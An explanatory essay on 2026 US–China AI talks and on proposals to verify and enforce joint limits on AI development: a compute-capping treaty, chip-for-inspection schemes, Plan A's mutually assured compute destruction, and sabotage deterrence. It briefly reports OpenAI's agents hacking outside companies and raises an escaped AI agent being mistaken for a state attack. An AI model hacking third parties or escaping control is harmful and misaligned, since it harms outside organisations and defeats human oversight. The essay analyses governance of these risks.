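Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that their governments would hold talks on AI. After the September summit in Washington, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that the governments would next exchange views on AI's risks and benefits in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AI was the seventh of the eight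 items in that report and took up three sentences.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's agents hacked at least two outside companies in July, and it is unclear from the published text whether the United States would have to warn China about a similar case. The two accounts also use different names for AI. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

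Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. A hotline requires little trust and could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other.

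The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails. The article also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more specific agreement between the two leaders, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring to decisions that AI makes, which is a narrower category. "Involved" could also mean very little, since it would cover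 an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent disclosed it in remarks to CNBC. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published a narrower agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

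Even a written promise would be difficult to check. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, warns that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political challenges. Inspectors could confirm that a drone needed human approval to fire, but a later software update could remove that requirement.

By early December, neither government had published any text that limited how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance, or that provided for inspections or penalties. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, strategic competition could overshadow the talks, and China has left the United States to shape the agenda by not publicly setting clear objectives.

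### Four ways to enforce a joint limit

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. The proposals differ mainly in what each country could check and what it would do if it caught the other cheating.

| Proposal | What the parties check | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty capping training | Where AI chips are and how they are used, plus research | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
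| Inspection agency | Whether each country enforces agreed safety rules | Loss of access to chips and markets |
| Plan A | Large data centres and chip factories | Destruction of data centres on both sides |
| Threatened sabotage | Nothing by agreement, since each state relies on its own intelligence | Hacking of or physical attack on the project |

### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Their treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned it. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have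 to be kept at a monitored site.

At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Horinger would reach the upper threshold in three and a half hours if the whole site could work on one training run. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss such a run. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices can take over some of the work.

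The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

Restricting research is the weakest part of the plan. Counting chips is like counting missile silos, but detecting banned research is more like finding secret germ laboratories, many of which the Soviet Union hid for years. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on chips alone would gradually stop working.

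The treaty also has to cover more than two countries. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. They concede that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building steps.

### Chips as a reward for inspection

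Another approach rewards countries for accepting inspections. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't making weapons. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators enforced agreed standards. Certified countries could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones, or to buy goods made with those countries' AI. As in the Montreal Protocol, each new member would make staying outside more expensive.

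This could work well for the many countries that import all their AI chips. China would be harder to persuade, because the chips would be worth less to it as Huawei's output grows. An offer of three million H200s would be generous today but worth much less to China in 2030.

AI chips offered as a reward for restraint could also be used to continue the race. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A supplier of AI chips would need a way to track them and to disable them if the recipient broke the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes devices on the chips that could report their location remotely, and a simpler method in which inspectors count chips and install cameras. Inspectors could use the simpler method immediately, but only if governments let them into the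 data centres.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a story. The project recommends the deal but does not predict it. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the United States and China would check each other's chips. The two governments would take joint control of new chips at the few factories that make them. They would trace existing chips, partly through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of all chips. By its calculation, a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez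 and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, write that the monitoring equipment would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent as much as each new data centre.

The AI Futures Project describes a deal in which the United States and China continue AI development under a ceiling on capability that they raise together. To deter cheating, American data centres are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones are in Canada. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other side keeps sending them a coded message. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's data centres and expects to lose its own. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

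Forethought, a research organisation, is sympathetic to the plan but worries that if the deal collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster, because companies would have kept adding chips while the deal held back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
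|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

Restraint then depends on the threat of destruction, which a government might not carry out. If China caught the United States cheating in 2040, it would have to give up its own data centres to destroy the American ones. Both countries would be left with older chips in storage, and China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. The American government could also have copied its best models elsewhere before the attack. China might therefore do better by racing than by attacking, and an American president who expected it to race would have less reason to fear the consequences of cheating.

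Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. A later government could still add chips if that proved safer, whereas companies would fiercely resist destroying chips they had already built. But software improvements leak more easily to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read.

Even if the threat were credible, the two countries would need a way to decide what counts as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that the plan gives no procedure for deciding this. In one episode of the story, an American president and Xi shout at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. One of the plan's creators replied that bargaining with good information would still be better than the current situation. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to put much of its economy within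 a rival's reach would want to know how disputes would be settled.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and technology change. He also notes that many of the monitoring systems do not exist yet, by the project's own assessment.

### Deterrence by sabotage

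The last proposal needs no treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. A rival might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then attack power supplies or data centres if that failed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it already deterred states to some extent, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Governments could make this deterrence more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

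An attacker does not automatically lose its own data centres, so this threat is easier to carry out than the one in Plan A. For the same reason, a state might carry it out against a rival that has done nothing dangerous.

Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. In a discussion below the review of Plan A, its author asks how well nuclear deterrence would work if the only warning were a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that missiles might have been launched. A state that waited for certainty could attack too late, and one that acted on suspicion could start a war. The threat of attack would also give states a reason to hide data centres or build them underground, which would make later inspections harder.

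### Why checking becomes harder with time

The rules that governments are willing to negotiate will depend partly on what inspectors can check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as the compute used for a training run, would not be enough to catch a state that was hiding its work. Closer checks bring back the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because an inspector who can read everything in a data centre can also steal its secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors and wiping their memories once they have reported, but both governments would still have to trust the auditors.

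Delay makes the task harder in two ways. First, the number of chips keeps growing. If inspectors always miss 1.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the total grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, the hidden compute after three years would equal nearly a quarter of all the AI compute in the world today.

The second is that better algorithms allow fewer chips to do the same work. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 in less than three years. After a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval under Scher and colleagues' treaty could produce a model as capable as one trained today with just enough compute to be banned. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven,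 equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

The two main plans take opposite approaches to research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues would stop it, while Plan A would require companies to publish it before any decision about which methods to ban. Publication makes secret progress harder, but it also gives any country that breaks the deal forbidden methods it can use at once.

Alexander thinks deals that don't rely on trust will become impossible once dangerous AI can run on hardware a university might own, because anyone could hide a few such machines. He expects that to take decades. An agreement would therefore be easiest to verify now, while most AI chips are still in large data centres. But governments may not be willing to sign one until after a serious accident, by which time more chips and better algorithms will have made checking harder.

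### Whether there is a race at all

Some people think the race with China is largely imaginary, or that talking about it helps create it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety even if nobody was racing.

The review of Plan A gives some reasons to doubt that China sees itself in a desperate race for superintelligence. China leads the United States in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. Its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI models threatens the country, and they may be right. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, which is a different aim from building superintelligence first.

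The "missile gap" shows how much damage a mistaken belief can do. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. The United States kept building anyway, reaching the 1,054 launchers that SALT I later froze. The Soviet Union then built even more, partly in response.

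The reply is that a race can happen even if neither government wants one. Companies in both countries compete for customers and investment whatever their governments intend. A government also has to prepare for what a rival could do, because the rival's intentions can change faster than anyone can build a data centre. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, even to a country that had never thought of itself as racing.

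People who reject restraint because of the race still need to show that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down. If China is not racing for superintelligence, slowing American companies is less risky than opponents of restraint usually assume. But China would also have less reason to accept inspections as invasive as those in Plan A, because the plan relies partly on China's fear of falling behind. One of Plan A's creators accepted this point in a reply to the review, and added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

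The United States could test some of these beliefs by offering to let Chinese inspectors count the chips at one American data centre in return for a count at Horinger. If China accepted, that would show that both governments were willing to give up a little secrecy. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government may turn inspectors away even when it has no forbidden programme to hide, as Saddam Hussein did at his palaces.
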